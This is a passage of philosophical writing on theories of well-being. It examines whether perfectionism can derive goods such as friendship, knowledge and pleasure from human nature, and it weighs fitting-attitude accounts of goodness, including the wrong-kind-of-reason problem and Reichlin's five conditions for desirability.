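Prinzing would regard that observation as an advantage. He thinks perfectionism doesn't compete with hedonism, the desire theory or a list, because it answers a later question than they do.

His example is a philosopher who has just published a paper in a prestigious journal. Saying that this is good for him because it fulfils his nature explains very little. A more helpful answer has two steps. Writing the paper was a skilful use of his intellect, and using his intellect skilfully is good for him because it fulfils his nature. Hedonism, the desire theory and the list are what Prinzing calls first-order theories, because they stop after the first step. Human nature comes in only at the second step, as what Frugé would call the connection.

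Different claims about our nature then lead to different first-order theories.

- **Hedonism.** A person is at bottom a subject of experience, and a subject of experience does well by having experiences that feel good.
- **The desire theory.** A person is at bottom a being with desires, and such a being does well when its desires are fulfilled.
- **An objective list.** A person is several things at once, and each of them has its own way of doing well.

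Prinzing himself prefers the list. On his account, health is good for us because we are biological organisms, and happiness because we are emotional beings. Pursuing our goals successfully is good for us because we are rational agents, and close relationships and a community are good for us because we are social beings. He doesn't claim that this list is complete.

This gives a list theorist an answer to Bradley's question about what the items have in common. She can still say that Ana's friendship is good for Ana because it is a friendship, and add that friendship benefits Ana because she is a social being. But the second explanation must add information that the first doesn't contain. "Friendship is good for us because we are beings for whom friendship is good" would add nothing, and "because we are social beings" helps only if we can find out what social beings are like, and what it is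 for them to do well, without first deciding that friendship is good for them.

Prinzing suggests that we can derive goods from human nature, and that this might help to settle old disputes. Some hedonists say that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects her experience, because otherwise it doesn't "touch" her. Prinzing thinks this sounds plausible only if a person is nothing more than a subject of experience. Antti Kauppinen holds that we are also agents, and that happiness is the good of an experiencer while meaning is the good of an agent. The argument about Nozick's experience machine would then depend partly on whether Kauppinen is right about what we are.

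I doubt that this establishes as much as Prinzing hopes. A hedonist can accept that human beings act, just as she accepts that they digest, and still deny that acting is the part of us that matters to our well-being. To refute her, one would have to show that it is, and it isn't obvious that a study of human nature could do so.

Prinzing also appeals to ordinary thought. People judge that a rose bush does well when it flowers, that a coastal redwood needs cool fog to reach its full height, and that it is good for a wolf to hunt in a pack. He thinks it would be strange if we ignored a creature's nature only when judging humans. He gives the example of deaf parents who refuse a treatment that would let their child hear. Critics object even if the child will be happy among other deaf people and later want to stay with them. Prinzing suggests the critics see hearing, and with it speech and music,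 as part of a full human life.

The example does show people reasoning as perfectionists do, but their conclusion depends heavily on how they describe the capacity. If the central capacity is for spoken language, the child misses something important. If it is for language in general, she may miss nothing of this kind, since she can say in sign language whatever she could have said aloud, though she would still miss out on music.

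### Why pleasure is the hardest good to derive

Suppose you sit on a warm bench for five minutes and the sun feels pleasant on your face. Someone beside you, whose life is otherwise just like yours, feels nothing. Those five minutes seem slightly better for you than for her. But you didn't learn or achieve anything, and your body worked no better than hers, so by Hurka's measures the five minutes were equally good for both of you. A perfectionist can trace the value of enjoying chess to the value of playing it, but your pleasure in the sun doesn't come from a valuable activity of that kind.

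The exercise of our capacity to feel does not easily explain why pleasure is good, because someone with a burnt hand exercises that capacity at least as much. Kauppinen (2023) develops this point, which he takes from Bradford, in *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*. It is appropriate to feel pain when injured, so if exercising the capacity well is good in itself, the pain of a burn would seem to be good in itself too.

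Perfectionists might answer that pain is bad only because it stops us from doing other things. But a blissful massage can distract an astronomer from the stars as much as a headache can, and she is worse off with the headache. Kraut suggests instead that pain is often a pathology of the sensory system, and so is bad in the way that disease is bad for any living thing. Sobel replies that pain usually results from something wrong elsewhere in the body. If a person broke her leg and felt nothing, her sensory system would be faulty as well as her leg.

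Kraut's condition that we must enjoy a thing to benefit from it doesn't solve the problem either. Sobel imagines someone who likes pistachio ice cream but loves chocolate. Both flavours meet the condition, and Kraut resists tying the size of a benefit to how much a person likes the thing, so he can't explain why the chocolate is better for her. Sobel thinks the same difficulty arises when she chooses between two careers or two spouses. Kraut could say that greater enjoyment brings greater benefit, but he would then need to show that this follows from what it is to develop our powers.

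Some perfectionists, including Robert Adams, deny that pleasure as such has value. Hurka instead came to hold that pleasure is good but not as a perfection. This is easier to believe, but it means that human nature explains only part of the list. If one good can belong there without being a perfection, so might others, and the derivation would not help us find them. Kraut later changed his view more radically, arguing in *The Quality of Life* that well-being consists entirely in the quality of our experience and that pleasure ranks below other kinds of good experience. Nandi Theunissen describes the book as a break with Kraut's earlier perfectionism.

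Bradford has tried to explain within the theory why pain is bad. She argues that nearly everyone has a standing aim to feel good and not bad, so a person in pain is failing at one of her aims, and failure is a bad output of practical reason. Fletcher objects that pain is bad for babies, who have no such aim. Kauppinen adds that taking away a suffering person's ability to reason would not be merciful if the suffering stayed the same.

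Kauppinen's own reply seems to be the best available. He argues that feelings have a built-in aim, which doesn't depend on what the person wants.

1. We do well when the capacities that make us who we are reach their built-in aims, and badly when those aims are frustrated.
2. The capacity to have good and bad feelings is one of these capacities. What a person enjoys and suffers from is as much a part of her as what she thinks.
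3. An unpleasant feeling, just because of how it feels, pushes us to get rid of it or of whatever is causing it. This capacity has finished its work only when no unpleasant feelings remain.
4. So as long as someone is in pain, a built-in aim of one of these capacities is frustrated.
5. Pain is therefore bad for her in itself, and a more intense pain is worse because it is further from meeting the aim.

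This account applies to babies, and it explains why pain is bad and pleasure isn't, although both exercise the capacity to feel. It may still seem to give the wrong reason, since agony is surely bad because it hurts, not because it frustrates an aim. Kauppinen answers that pain is bad because of how it feels, and that the theory explains, at a different level, why feeling like that is bad for someone.

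The argument is less complete for pleasure. If the aim of unpleasant feelings is their own absence, a patient under general anaesthetic meets it perfectly, but she feels no pleasure. Pleasure therefore needs its own aim. Kauppinen discusses Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward's theory that a pleasant experience has the content of a command to have more of it. But your pleasure on the bench in the sun was steady, so on that theory you never quite fulfilled the command. It might be better to say that the aim of a pleasure is to continue, which yours did for five minutes. That sounds plausible to me, though a critic could suspect that we chose this aim because we already believed that pleasure was good.

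Kauppinen also gives up the claim that our good depends on our being human. He replaces human nature with the capacities that define a particular subject, partly to avoid having to prove that human nature exists. Since dogs have feelings too, he can explain in the same way why lying in the sun is good for a dog and for its owner, without deriving that good from anything essential to human beings.

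## The problem of selecting which parts of human nature count

Perfectionists derive goods from a short set of capacities, such as reasoning, feeling and living with other people. But humans can also sweat, hold grudges and humiliate one another, and hardly anyone thinks developing these abilities makes a person better off. The selection problem is to explain why reasoning counts and humiliating people doesn't, without relying on a prior view of what is good for us.

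To solve it, a perfectionist needs a criterion that meets two conditions.

1. We can find out whether a capacity meets the criterion without first deciding whether exercising it is good for anyone.
2. The capacities that meet it are the ones whose exercise is good for us.

It is easy to meet either condition without the other. The criterion "capacities whose names begin with R" doesn't depend on value, but it includes ridicule as well as reasoning. "Capacities worth exercising" includes only the right capacities, but it can't help anyone identify them, because applying it requires already knowing which capacities are worth exercising.

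### Four criteria and what they let in

Aristotle looked for an activity that only human beings engage in. Bernard Williams objected in *Morality* (1972) that someone who searched for such activities without preconceptions might end up urging people to light fires, have sex without regard to season, ruin the environment or kill things for fun. Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, adds that humans may be the only creatures capable of deliberately inflicting psychological torment. Counting only what is unique to humans also leaves out pleasure, since other animals feel it, and makes our good depend on what other creatures are like. If we discovered beings on a distant planet who reason as well as we do, it would be odd to conclude that reasoning had stopped being good for us.

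Another possible criterion is what all human beings do. Sher uses a version of it that focuses on capacities nearly everyone has and can hardly help using. These include forming beliefs and making decisions, but seemingly also envy and self-deception. The criterion also makes it hard to count rare abilities, such as composing a fugue. A perfectionist who wants to count composing a fugue will probably say that it exercises a more general ability to plan and carry out something difficult, but burglary exercises that ability too.

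On Hurka's criterion, a capacity counts only if nothing could lack it and still be human. Gilabert points out that being able to block the sun from other people's view is essential to us in this sense. Hurka can exclude this ability because he also requires that the property depend on our being alive, and a wall can block the sun too. It is less clear that he can exclude the production of elaborate sweat stains, an example von Kriegstein takes from Philip Kitcher, because sweating does depend on being alive.

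The same criterion is also too strict. Some human beings can't reason about what to do, for example because of a severe brain injury, so practical reasoning isn't essential to being human. Hurka replies that such people are "almost-human" and that we can respond to them in some of the ways we respond to others, given the features they share with us. Gilabert says this label "leaves an awful taste in the mouth". It also seems false, because we are more confident that a man with a brain injury is human than of any theory about the human essence.

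A fourth possibility is to count the capacities that have a biological function, meaning roughly that they survived partly because of what they did for our ancestors. This criterion deals with Kitcher's example, because sweating has a function but making patterns on a shirt does not. However, it may include jealousy and distrust of strangers, if they helped our ancestors to leave descendants. It may also exclude reading, because writing is only about five thousand years old and natural selection has had little time to produce a capacity for reading.

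It is doubtful whether even the clearest biological functions are good in themselves. Hurka counts good digestion as part of physical perfection, but in *Problems for Perfectionism*, Bradford (2017) treats digestion as merely a means to well-being. Suppose two people are equally comfortable, energetic and long-lived, but one digests her food slightly more efficiently. It is hard to believe that this makes her life better, so Bradford seems to be right.

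### Kitcher's dilemma

Kitcher (1999), in *Essence and Perfection*, turned difficulties like these into a dilemma for Hurka. An account of human nature either uses no value judgements and picks out the wrong features, or relies on value judgements to pick out the right ones.

Suppose a perfectionist keeps value out of her account and accepts that producing sweat stains exercises a central human capacity. She says that friendship is good for Ana because it too exercises a central human capacity. But if producing sweat stains does this without being good for anyone, then exercising such a capacity can't fully explain why friendship is good for Ana. Similarly, having a front door can't fully explain why a house is illegal if legal houses have front doors too.

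She could insist that the stains really are good for the person who makes them, but then she can hardly recommend her theory for its plausible list. Becoming a pluralist, as Hurka did to make room for pleasure, wouldn't solve the problem either. As von Kriegstein notes, this kind of move doesn't help when the list is too long. A second source of value can add a missing good, but it can't remove a worthless item that the first source supplies.

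Suppose a theorist leaves sweat stains and cruelty out of her account of human nature because she thinks they aren't good for people. Her theory will then fit our judgements, but only because she used those judgements to build it. She will cite her account of human nature to explain why friendship is on her list of goods and cruelty isn't, but she will have to cite the list to explain why that account includes affection and not malice.

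A single word can bring judgements about value into a theory. Von Kriegstein observes that Bradford's earlier work described the good as the "excellent exercise" of human capacities, but that she has since mostly left out "excellent". A confidence trickster may understand people's feelings better than most of their friends do. If we deny that he exercises this capacity excellently, we are probably relying on our low opinion of fraud. Without the word "excellent", though, we have to admit that he exercises it a great deal.

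### Hurka's appeal to explanation

Hurka proposes a way to identify the human essence without mentioning value. Chemists consider gold's atomic number essential to it partly because it explains so many of gold's other properties. Similarly, we can ask which properties do most to explain what people do. To explain why a woman took her umbrella to work, we might mention her belief that it would rain and her intention to stay dry. A theory of the person that left out beliefs and intentions would explain very little of human life, so there is a case for treating rationality as essential.

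Explanatory depth could also help exclude some of the wrong features. Von Kriegstein imagines discovering that discriminating against perceived outsiders is a central human capacity. Hurka could reply that such discrimination requires beliefs about who the outsiders are and intentions about how to treat them. Rationality would then be the deeper property, because it also explains much that has nothing to do with outsiders.

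However, the rationality that explains why someone took an umbrella is very modest. Almost everyone has that much, including people who know little and achieve little. Hurka needs a further step to show that someone with many justified true beliefs realises her nature to a higher degree. According to von Kriegstein, Hurka considers several plausible interpretations of what it is to exercise theoretical rationality to a high degree, and chooses knowledge because it is the most valuable.

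Hurka uses a value-free method to find the capacity and a judgement about value to say what it is to exercise it well. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, and Hurka had already defended the perfectionist principle directly in the first part of his book, without relying on the plausibility of the resulting list. But human nature then explains only the outline of his list. It explains why some condition of our beliefs is good for us, but we need the judgement about value to identify that condition as knowledge.

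### Foot and Thompson on the norms of a species

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson would object to the demand for a value-free account of human nature. They think we can't describe any living thing's nature without using standards of how things of its kind should be. Thompson points to sentences such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". This can be true even if most mayflies die long before breeding, so it isn't a statistical claim. It describes how a mayfly's life goes when nothing interferes, and so gives a standard by which a mayfly that never breeds falls short.

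In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot adds that a feature sets a standard only if it plays a part in the life of the species. If the round blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing for the bird, a blue tit without one isn't defective. An owl that can't see in the dark is defective, because owls hunt at night. Foot applies the same reasoning to human beings, who need to be able to rely on one another's promises, much as wolves need to hunt together.

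This works well for excluding trivial features. A person who can't produce an interesting sweat stain lacks nothing that human beings need to live. It also gives Foot a reason to exclude cruelty, since people who torment each other will find it hard to live together.

But von Kriegstein points out that Foot and Thompson are asking what makes something good of its kind, not offering a theory of well-being. Foot describes a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt. It is a defective wolf, but it gets the same food for less effort and risk, and we might well think it is better off. Someone who wants to use Foot's standards to explain what is good for Ana must also show that she benefits from meeting them.

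We also need a way to decide which features play the right part in human life. For owls, we can ask what helps them to survive and reproduce. Foot doesn't think that this settles what is good for human beings, and she is surely right to deny that choosing not to have children is a defective choice. But if survival and reproduction don't set the standard, we need to know what human activities should contribute to. If the answer is a good human life, we must already know something about what makes a human life good before we can tell which features matter. Foot may accept this, because she never claimed to derive the standard from anything value-free, but a perfectionist who wants to derive a list can't use her standard to do so.

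### Whether a discovery about our nature would change our minds

Dorsey (2010) raises a different doubt about the perfectionist principle in *Three Arguments for Perfectionism*. On von Kriegstein's account, Dorsey contends that the principle and a theory of the central human capacities, however convincing the theory was, would never lead us to change a considered judgement about well-being. If the best possible science and metaphysics showed that humiliating the weak is as central to human nature as reasoning, few of us would conclude that bullies are better off for their bullying. We would say that we should leave this part of our nature undeveloped.

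If we would react that way, we don't seem to believe that exercising a capacity is good because the capacity is part of human nature. At most, we believe this about the capacities we already approve of. Von Kriegstein suggests asking whether we are more confident that discriminating against outsiders isn't good in itself or that the perfectionist principle is true. He expects few people to choose the principle.

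Bradford defends perfectionism against this sort of objection. If an account of human nature has an absurd result, she thinks we may reject the account and keep the general idea that developing our nature is good. She allows that if every possible account failed, this would be good evidence against the general idea too. She also suggests that some of the supposedly wrong features wouldn't be on the list. For example, humans have the capacity to suffer hypothermia, but hypothermia kills people, so developing this capacity would conflict with developing the others.

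The point about conflict is useful because it excludes some features without our having to judge whether they are good. But it excludes only those that interfere with the rest of our nature. A tyrant might torment his enemies for fifty years and still be healthy, well informed and capable of complicated plans, and he might even have close friends. If we exclude his cruelty because it conflicts with sympathy, we could equally exclude sympathy because it conflicts with cruelty, unless we have a reason to prefer one.

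If perfectionists blame a particular account of human nature for these objections, rather than the general idea that developing human nature is good, they have no list of goods until they find a better account. The general idea alone doesn't determine whether friendship is good for anyone. It may withstand every objection of this kind, but because it is compatible with any list, it can't explain why we should accept one in particular.

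Dorsey may have overstated his case, though. We are very sure that bullying isn't good for the bully, but it is hard to say whether Mei is better off for learning of the hospital's mistake. If someone convinced me that wanting to understand one's own life is central to being a person, I might become a little more inclined to think that she is. It seems that a theory of human nature could influence our judgements in cases like this, where we had no firm opinion.

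### Bradford's deep problem

Bradford is more worried about what she calls the deep problem. Even if perfectionists could say exactly which capacities are central, they would still have to explain why developing them is good. Shea and Kintz (2022), in *A Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism*, quote her remark that perfectionism "unifies, but how does it explain goodness?" She thinks the theory can help us add items to the list and detect impostors, but that it doesn't explain why the shared feature is good.

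She considers three answers.

- Some more basic value might explain why developing human capacities is good. Nozick proposed organic unity, which is roughly the bringing together of diverse parts into a whole. But few philosophers accept his theory, and Bradford doesn't think that anyone has proposed a clearly better candidate.
- An Aristotelian might say that to develop our capacities is to flourish, and that flourishing just is what is good for us, so there is nothing more to explain. Bradford rejects this too. A hedonist who thinks that only pleasure is good for people doesn't seem to be confused about what words mean.
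- A perfectionist might borrow Fletcher's reply that all explanation stops somewhere. This is the answer that Bradford mainly relies on.

Fletcher's reply defends perfectionism against hedonists, but it gives list theorists little reason to become perfectionists. Someone who says that nothing explains why developing our capacities benefits us could as easily say the same about friendship. The perfectionist still has the advantage of leaving only one fact unexplained instead of several. In later work, Bradford herself says that perfectionism's main advantage is its "unifying explanation for our good". But that advantage depends on solving the selection problem. If a perfectionist has to decide separately that reasoning counts, that affection counts and that malice doesn't, her theory contains as many unexplained decisions as a list.

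Shea and Kintz try to go deeper by reviving Aquinas's doctrine that being and goodness are the same thing under different descriptions. In their example, a cheetah cub becomes more completely a cheetah when it grows up and runs at 70 miles an hour. On their view, a human being who exercises her characteristic capacities likewise becomes more completely what she is, and this is good because being and goodness are the same. Hurka had already dismissed the doctrine as strange and of no help in deciding what to do.

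The doctrine doesn't specify which capacities to include, since an apprentice torturer also becomes something he previously had only the potential to be. Shea and Kintz tend to agree with Aquinas that the human essence determines which powers are relevant, but they leave the matter open because this is controversial. They note that most perfectionists include physical, cognitive, volitional and social powers. This agreement might show that perfectionists have found something real, or that they began with similar views about which lives are good.

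### Perfectionism without human nature

Gilabert thinks perfectionists should stop relying on human nature. On his revised theory, it is good for a person to develop and exercise her valuable capacities, whether or not other human beings have them. He argues that if Ana can reason and someone else can't, it is still good for Ana to use her reason, so reasoning doesn't need to be part of what makes everyone human to be good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories that start from what is valuable rather than from human nature "objective goods perfectionism". Bradford says even the older tradition is less tied to human nature than people assume, since Rawls described perfectionism as concerned with human excellence and gave human nature no role in establishing it.

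Gilabert's theory escapes most of the counterexamples. Casting shadows and tormenting people don't count, because these capacities aren't valuable. Someone with a brain injury still has other capacities worth exercising, and we needn't call him almost human. Pleasure can count even though dogs feel it.

The drawback is that we now need to know what makes a capacity valuable. In one passage Gilabert says that a feature is valuable if the person would be worse off without it and should respond to it favourably. But being worse off means having lower well-being. If "Ana's capacity for affection is valuable" partly means that she would be worse off without it, then the claim does little to explain why exercising that capacity is good for her.

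Gilabert also holds that certain valuable capacities give people dignity, a status that calls for respect, and that well-being consists at least partly in developing and exercising those capacities. This connects how we should treat people with what is good for them. But he describes the basis of dignity as a diverse set of capacities, and he doesn't claim that a person needs all of them. We can therefore ask what the capacities in this set have in common, as Bradley asked about the goods on a list.

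A narrower theory avoids the question of which parts of human nature count by choosing a single capacity. David Brink, following the nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green, holds that people are above all agents who can step back from their desires and ask what they have reason to do. Bradford denies that this view is circular, since the claim that someone can respond to reasons doesn't already include the claim that doing so is good for her.

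The theory can also accommodate Bradford's example of Ronald, who would rather be a farmer than a physicist. Farming would presumably be more pleasant for him, so he has some reason to choose it, and by choosing it he exercises his capacity to respond to reasons. But this assumes that Ronald has a reason to do what is pleasant. If he has that reason because pleasure is good for him, then the goodness of pleasure comes before the exercise of his rational agency, and we still need to explain why pleasure is good. The same is true of friendship, since someone who cultivates a friendship for a good reason must already have that reason.

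### Whether adjusting the theory to the list is circular

Most perfectionists let their views about well-being influence their account of human nature, and then use that account to explain well-being. This is an instance of what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a general method in which we adjust both our principles and our judgements about particular cases until they agree.

Gilabert argues convincingly that this isn't a vicious circle. Our judgement that friendship is good for people can be evidence that the capacity for affection matters, and the importance of that capacity can be what makes friendship good. Similarly, a doctor can infer from a rash that a child has measles and then explain the rash by the measles without arguing in a circle.

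But the doctor could turn out to be wrong. Measles has other symptoms, and a blood test could show that the child doesn't have it. If she changed her definition of measles whenever a patient's symptoms didn't match, her diagnoses would always fit the facts but be worthless. Von Kriegstein suspects that perfectionists are in this position. In his view, someone without independent grounds for the perfectionist principle should treat each bad result as a reason to give it up.

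That seems a little too strict. Scientists often adjust a promising theory after a bad result, which is reasonable if the adjusted theory also gets right other things they weren't trying to fit. A perfectionist could use our judgements about knowledge and achievement to settle her account of human nature, then check whether it also gives plausible results about friendship, pleasure and cruelty. Hurka's account does only moderately well on this check, because it has trouble with quiet friendships, pleasure and the well-organised fraud. If he changed the account to deal with each of these separately, its fit with our judgements would be very weak evidence for it.

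Prinzing recommends that we first reach an independent understanding of human nature, and then use it to decide what makes things good for us. This is difficult in practice. He imagines someone who says that our values make us who we are, and that well-being therefore consists in fulfilling them. Prinzing doesn't find this very plausible. But it is hard to tell whether he is rejecting a claim about what people are, or whether the claim seems wrong to him because he already believes that health and friendship are good for people whatever they value.

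An account adjusted in this way can still correct a list to some extent, by settling doubtful cases like Mei's and by exposing inconsistencies. For example, someone might count athletic excellence as a good because human beings have bodies, but deny that health is good in itself. But the account can't overturn a judgement that we would rather keep than the account. Someone firmly convinced that pleasure isn't good for people, or that a certain kind of conquest is, will adjust her view of human nature to match.

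### If human nature can change

Perfectionists have usually assumed that human nature stays the same, but medicine may let us change it. Gilabert asks whether we could have reason to give ourselves capacities that human beings now lack, such as the night vision of cats or the sonar of dolphins. If we could have such a reason, what is good for us can't depend only on the nature we already have.

His examples aren't ideal, because night vision might be worth having merely to prevent falls. A better example would be a new sense that opened up a kind of beauty no human has experienced. A perfectionist who judges lives by our present nature has to say that using this sense would add nothing to anyone's life, except perhaps by exercising some older capacity. If she instead judges people by whatever nature they have after a change, she has to say that children who have been altered so that they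 can never feel affection lack nothing by having no friends. Gilabert can give the more natural verdict on both cases: the new sense would be a gain if it was a valuable capacity, and the children have lost a valuable capacity. But he can say this only because he begins by asking which capacities are valuable.

The same difficulty arises for people who want to protect human nature from such changes. In *Transcending Our Biology*, Kirkham describes a widely shared intuition that nature, or perhaps human nature, limits what we should try to do, and argues that virtue ethics can provide a defensible version of it. In *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, Goldin (2023) asks how we can know which human essence deserves protection. Leon Kass appealed to the wisdom of repugnance, but Goldin objects that this appeal can too easily be used to defend irrational bias. Ageing is at least as universal among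 human beings as love for one's children, so someone who thinks that doctors may slow ageing but mustn't weaken that love can't defend this view by appealing to human nature alone.

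## Goodness as what merits desire

On Gilabert's theory, a person does well by developing her valuable capacities, but that leaves open what it is for anything to be valuable. Fitting-attitude accounts answer this without mentioning human nature, by holding that to be good is to merit a favourable attitude, such as desire or admiration. A list theorist who accepted this could say that friendship, knowledge and achievement are all good for people because they all merit desire. Critics suspect that saying they merit desire is only another way of saying that they are good.

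### From Brentano to Scanlon

In *The Strike of the Demon*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004) trace the idea to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that a thing is good when the love directed at it is correct. By "love" he meant a kind of pleasure we can take in anything, not only in people. One thing is better than another when it is correct to prefer it. Love can be mistaken, as a belief can, so loving a thing doesn't make it good.

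W. D. Ross objected that such definitions are circular. To admire something is partly to think it good, so "worthy of admiration" would partly mean "worthy of being thought good". A. C. Ewing replied in *The Definition of Good* (1947) that we admire a brave woman for what she did, and needn't first judge that her bravery is good. He defined the good as the "fitting object of a pro attitude", and counted choice, desire, liking, pursuit and admiration among the pro attitudes. By "fitting" he meant that we ought to have the attitude, though this needn't be a moral "ought". Pleasure is good, for example, but it isn't obvious that anyone has a moral duty to favour it.

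T. M. Scanlon revived the idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), using reasons in place of fittingness. On his view, for friendship to be good is just for it to have features that give us a reason to want it. He called this a "buck-passing" account, because he passes the job of providing reasons from goodness to the features that make a thing good.

The general formula is that a thing is good for its own sake if and only if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake. "Favour" stands for whichever attitude suits the case, since a courageous man may merit admiration without meriting affection. On this formula, being good just is being worth caring about, so we need no separate explanation of why we should care about good things.

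It is less clear which attitudes count as favourable. A reason to admire a vase suggests that the vase is valuable, while a reason to examine it doesn't. Ewing's remark that a pro attitude is any favourable attitude doesn't explain this difference. Bykvist (*No good fit*, 2009) thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to this problem, which lies behind the old complaint of circularity. The problem is smaller for well-being, because a theorist can settle on one attitude, wanting something for a person's sake.

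### Good for someone

The general formula leaves out who benefits. If a cruel man deserves to suffer, it may be fitting to want him to suffer, but his suffering is still bad for him. Asking what the person herself has reason to want doesn't solve this, because Ana may have reason to want a famine on another continent to end even if its ending adds nothing to her life.

Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen instead makes the person part of the attitude. On the analysis he defends in *Personal Value* (2011), a thing has value for Ana if and only if there is reason to favour it for Ana's sake. The reason needn't be hers alone, since a stranger who hears about Ana's friendship can recognise that it is worth wanting for her sake. Rønnow-Rasmussen means "personal value" to cover more than well-being, but we can narrow the attitude to get a formula for well-being: a thing is good for Ana in itself if and only if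 it is fitting to want it for her sake and not as a means to something else.

*Confusing Welfare and Happiness* (2009), a blog post by Richard Chappell, applies a similar formula to a man whom others subtly mock without his noticing. He and those who care about him may have reason to hope that this never happens, even though he would feel no different. A hedonist can accept the formula but reject this verdict, because she thinks that only pleasant experiences are worth wanting for anyone's sake. The formula therefore doesn't settle the dispute between hedonists and objective list theorists, who can still disagree about what merits desire.

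The formula also depends on the phrase "for her sake". If wanting something for Ana's sake means wanting it because it would be good for her, the formula is circular. Stephen Darwall tries to avoid this by starting from what it is to care about someone.

### The demon and the saucer of mud

Roger Crisp raised the best-known difficulty in a book review in 2000. He imagined an evil demon who will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. You then have an excellent reason to prefer the saucer, but it isn't good. If being good were just a matter of there being reasons for a favourable attitude, the saucer would be good. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem.

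Your desire for the saucer is what protects you, and you could have that desire even if the saucer didn't exist, so one can't answer that the saucer is good as a means of escaping pain. The demon can also insist that you want the saucer for its own sake. The formula for well-being has the same problem. Suppose the demon will hurt Ana unless her mother wants her to have the saucer for Ana's own sake. Her mother has a strong reason to want this, but having the saucer would not benefit Ana.

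The problem also arises without demons. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out, a hedonist may think that people who pursue only pleasure get less of it, and so have reason to want knowledge for its own sake. She still thinks that only pleasure is good. If any reason for wanting knowledge were enough to make it good, hedonism would be false by definition, and a list theorist shouldn't want to refute it that way.

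Philosophers have proposed several repairs.

Parfit distinguished reasons that come from facts about the thing we want from reasons that come from facts about our wanting it. The demon seems to supply only the second kind. However, if wanting the saucer would save you from pain, then the saucer has the feature that wanting it would save you. That feature may seem contrived, but Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also imagine a demon who demands that you admire him. His readiness to punish you if you don't is a real fact about him, and it gives you a reason to admire him without making him admirable.

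We could count only a thing's internal features, meaning those it has independently of everything else. This excludes the threat, but also a dress that people treasure because it belonged to Princess Diana. Some philosophers reply that the fact that she owned the dress has value, not the dress itself.

Allan Gibbard and Parfit hold that the threat gives you no reason to want the mud, only a reason to want to have that desire and to bring it about if you can. Similarly, a bribe might give you a reason to get yourself hypnotised into believing that the earth is flat, but it gives you no reason to believe that it is. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen don't share this intuition. They ask why a desire's good effects shouldn't be reasons to have it, since an action's good effects are reasons to do it.

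They prefer to require that the right kind of reason both justify the attitude and appear in it as its ground. When you admire a brave woman, her bravery justifies your admiration and is also what you admire her for. You would hardly admire the demon for his threat. But he could demand that you admire him for his determination to punish anyone who doesn't, so they doubt that this requirement works in every case.

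Others drop reasons from the definition and rely on fittingness alone. You may have an overwhelming reason to admire the demon, but admiration still doesn't fit him. One worry is that fittingness then seems unimportant, since it would be absurd to let the world explode just to have fitting attitudes. *Fittingness and Normativity* (2014), another post by Chappell, answers that it is fitting to care more about saving the world than about having fitting attitudes. Selim Berker, in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, argues that the fitting is a normative family of its own, separate from both the good and the required. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Reasons or Fittingness First*, argues that accounts that start from reasons are no worse off than those that start from fittingness.

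Starting from fit gives the most natural description of the demon case, but it requires a standard for when a desire fits. A belief fits when it is true. If a desire fits when its object is good, the account is circular. Even a successful repair would only keep mud off the list, where nobody had proposed to put it, and we would still have to decide whether knowledge merits desire for its own sake or only for the pleasure it brings.

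### Heathwood and the pain that is over

In *Fitting Attitudes and Welfare* (2008), Heathwood objects to analysing well-being in terms of fitting attitudes. As Jens Johansson summarises the objection in *Fitting Attitudes, Welfare, and Time* (2009), Heathwood first argues that a fitting-attitude analysis of plain goodness is tenable only if we can analyse well-being in the same way. He then argues that we can't, because of our bias towards the future. Kauppinen, in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias*, describes this bias as regarding a given amount of pain as less bad when it is past than when it is still to come.

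An example from Parfit shows how the argument can work. You wake up in hospital and can't remember the day before. Either you had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or you will have one hour of it later today.

1. Ten hours of agony are worse for you than one.
2. It is fitting for you to hope that you are the patient who has already had the ten hours.
3. If to be better for you is to be what it is fitting to prefer for your sake, then the ten hours are better for you than the one.
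4. The first claim contradicts this, so the analysis is wrong.

Someone could reject the second step and say that we should care about past and future pain equally. Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, report that many philosophers consider the bias towards the future permissible, although most condemn the preference for nearer pleasures over later ones. Kauppinen says that the bias towards the future has also come under effective attack. Still, Heathwood needs only the weaker claim that this bias is permissible. If the shorter operation is better for you, the analysis implies that you ought to prefer it and that hoping for the longer one is a mistake.

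Johansson argues that the analysis holds if we are careful about tense and distinguish what is good in itself from what is good because of something else. A defender could also appeal to other people's attitudes. Parfit imagined an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of pain, and then learns that the pain is already over and she is dead. Parfit didn't think this news should greatly relieve the exile. So perhaps someone who wants things for another person's sake doesn't discount that person's past pain, or discounts it much less. If so, the defender could say that we should judge which operation is worse by the preferences of someone who wants things for the patient's sake.

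This reply seems promising, but the analysis now has to favour the onlooker's attitudes over the patient's, although both want what they want for the patient's sake. A defender can't give the obvious justification, that the onlooker sees more clearly which operation is worse for the patient, because on this analysis the fitting preference is supposed to be what makes one operation worse than the other.

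### Reichlin's five conditions

Reichlin uses desirability to explain what makes things good for a person, an explanation that objective lists lack. He starts from Henry Sidgwick's definition of a person's ultimate good as what that person should desire if their desires were in harmony with reason and they considered only their own existence. Sidgwick concluded that only pleasant consciousness is good. Reichlin keeps the idea of desirability but rejects this conclusion. He can do so because the definition doesn't specify which desires are in harmony with reason. To specify them, he proposes five conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a thing to be desirable.

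1. Most people desire it most of the time.
2. Most people who get it welcome and enjoy it, even if they didn't want it beforehand. A shy man who is talked into making friends may find that his life is better for it.
3. The satisfaction lasts. Revenge pleases people only briefly.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it, as someone may who has always taken her family for granted.
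5. People miss it deeply when they lose it, as they miss their health or their political freedom.

Reichlin applies these conditions to each of his six goods. For knowledge, he observes that people want at least some of it, that education brings further satisfactions, and that losing one's cognitive powers in old age causes deep anguish. An advantage of this test over Fletcher's is that much of it is empirical. Psychologists could investigate whether autonomy brings lasting satisfaction without first deciding whether it is good for people.

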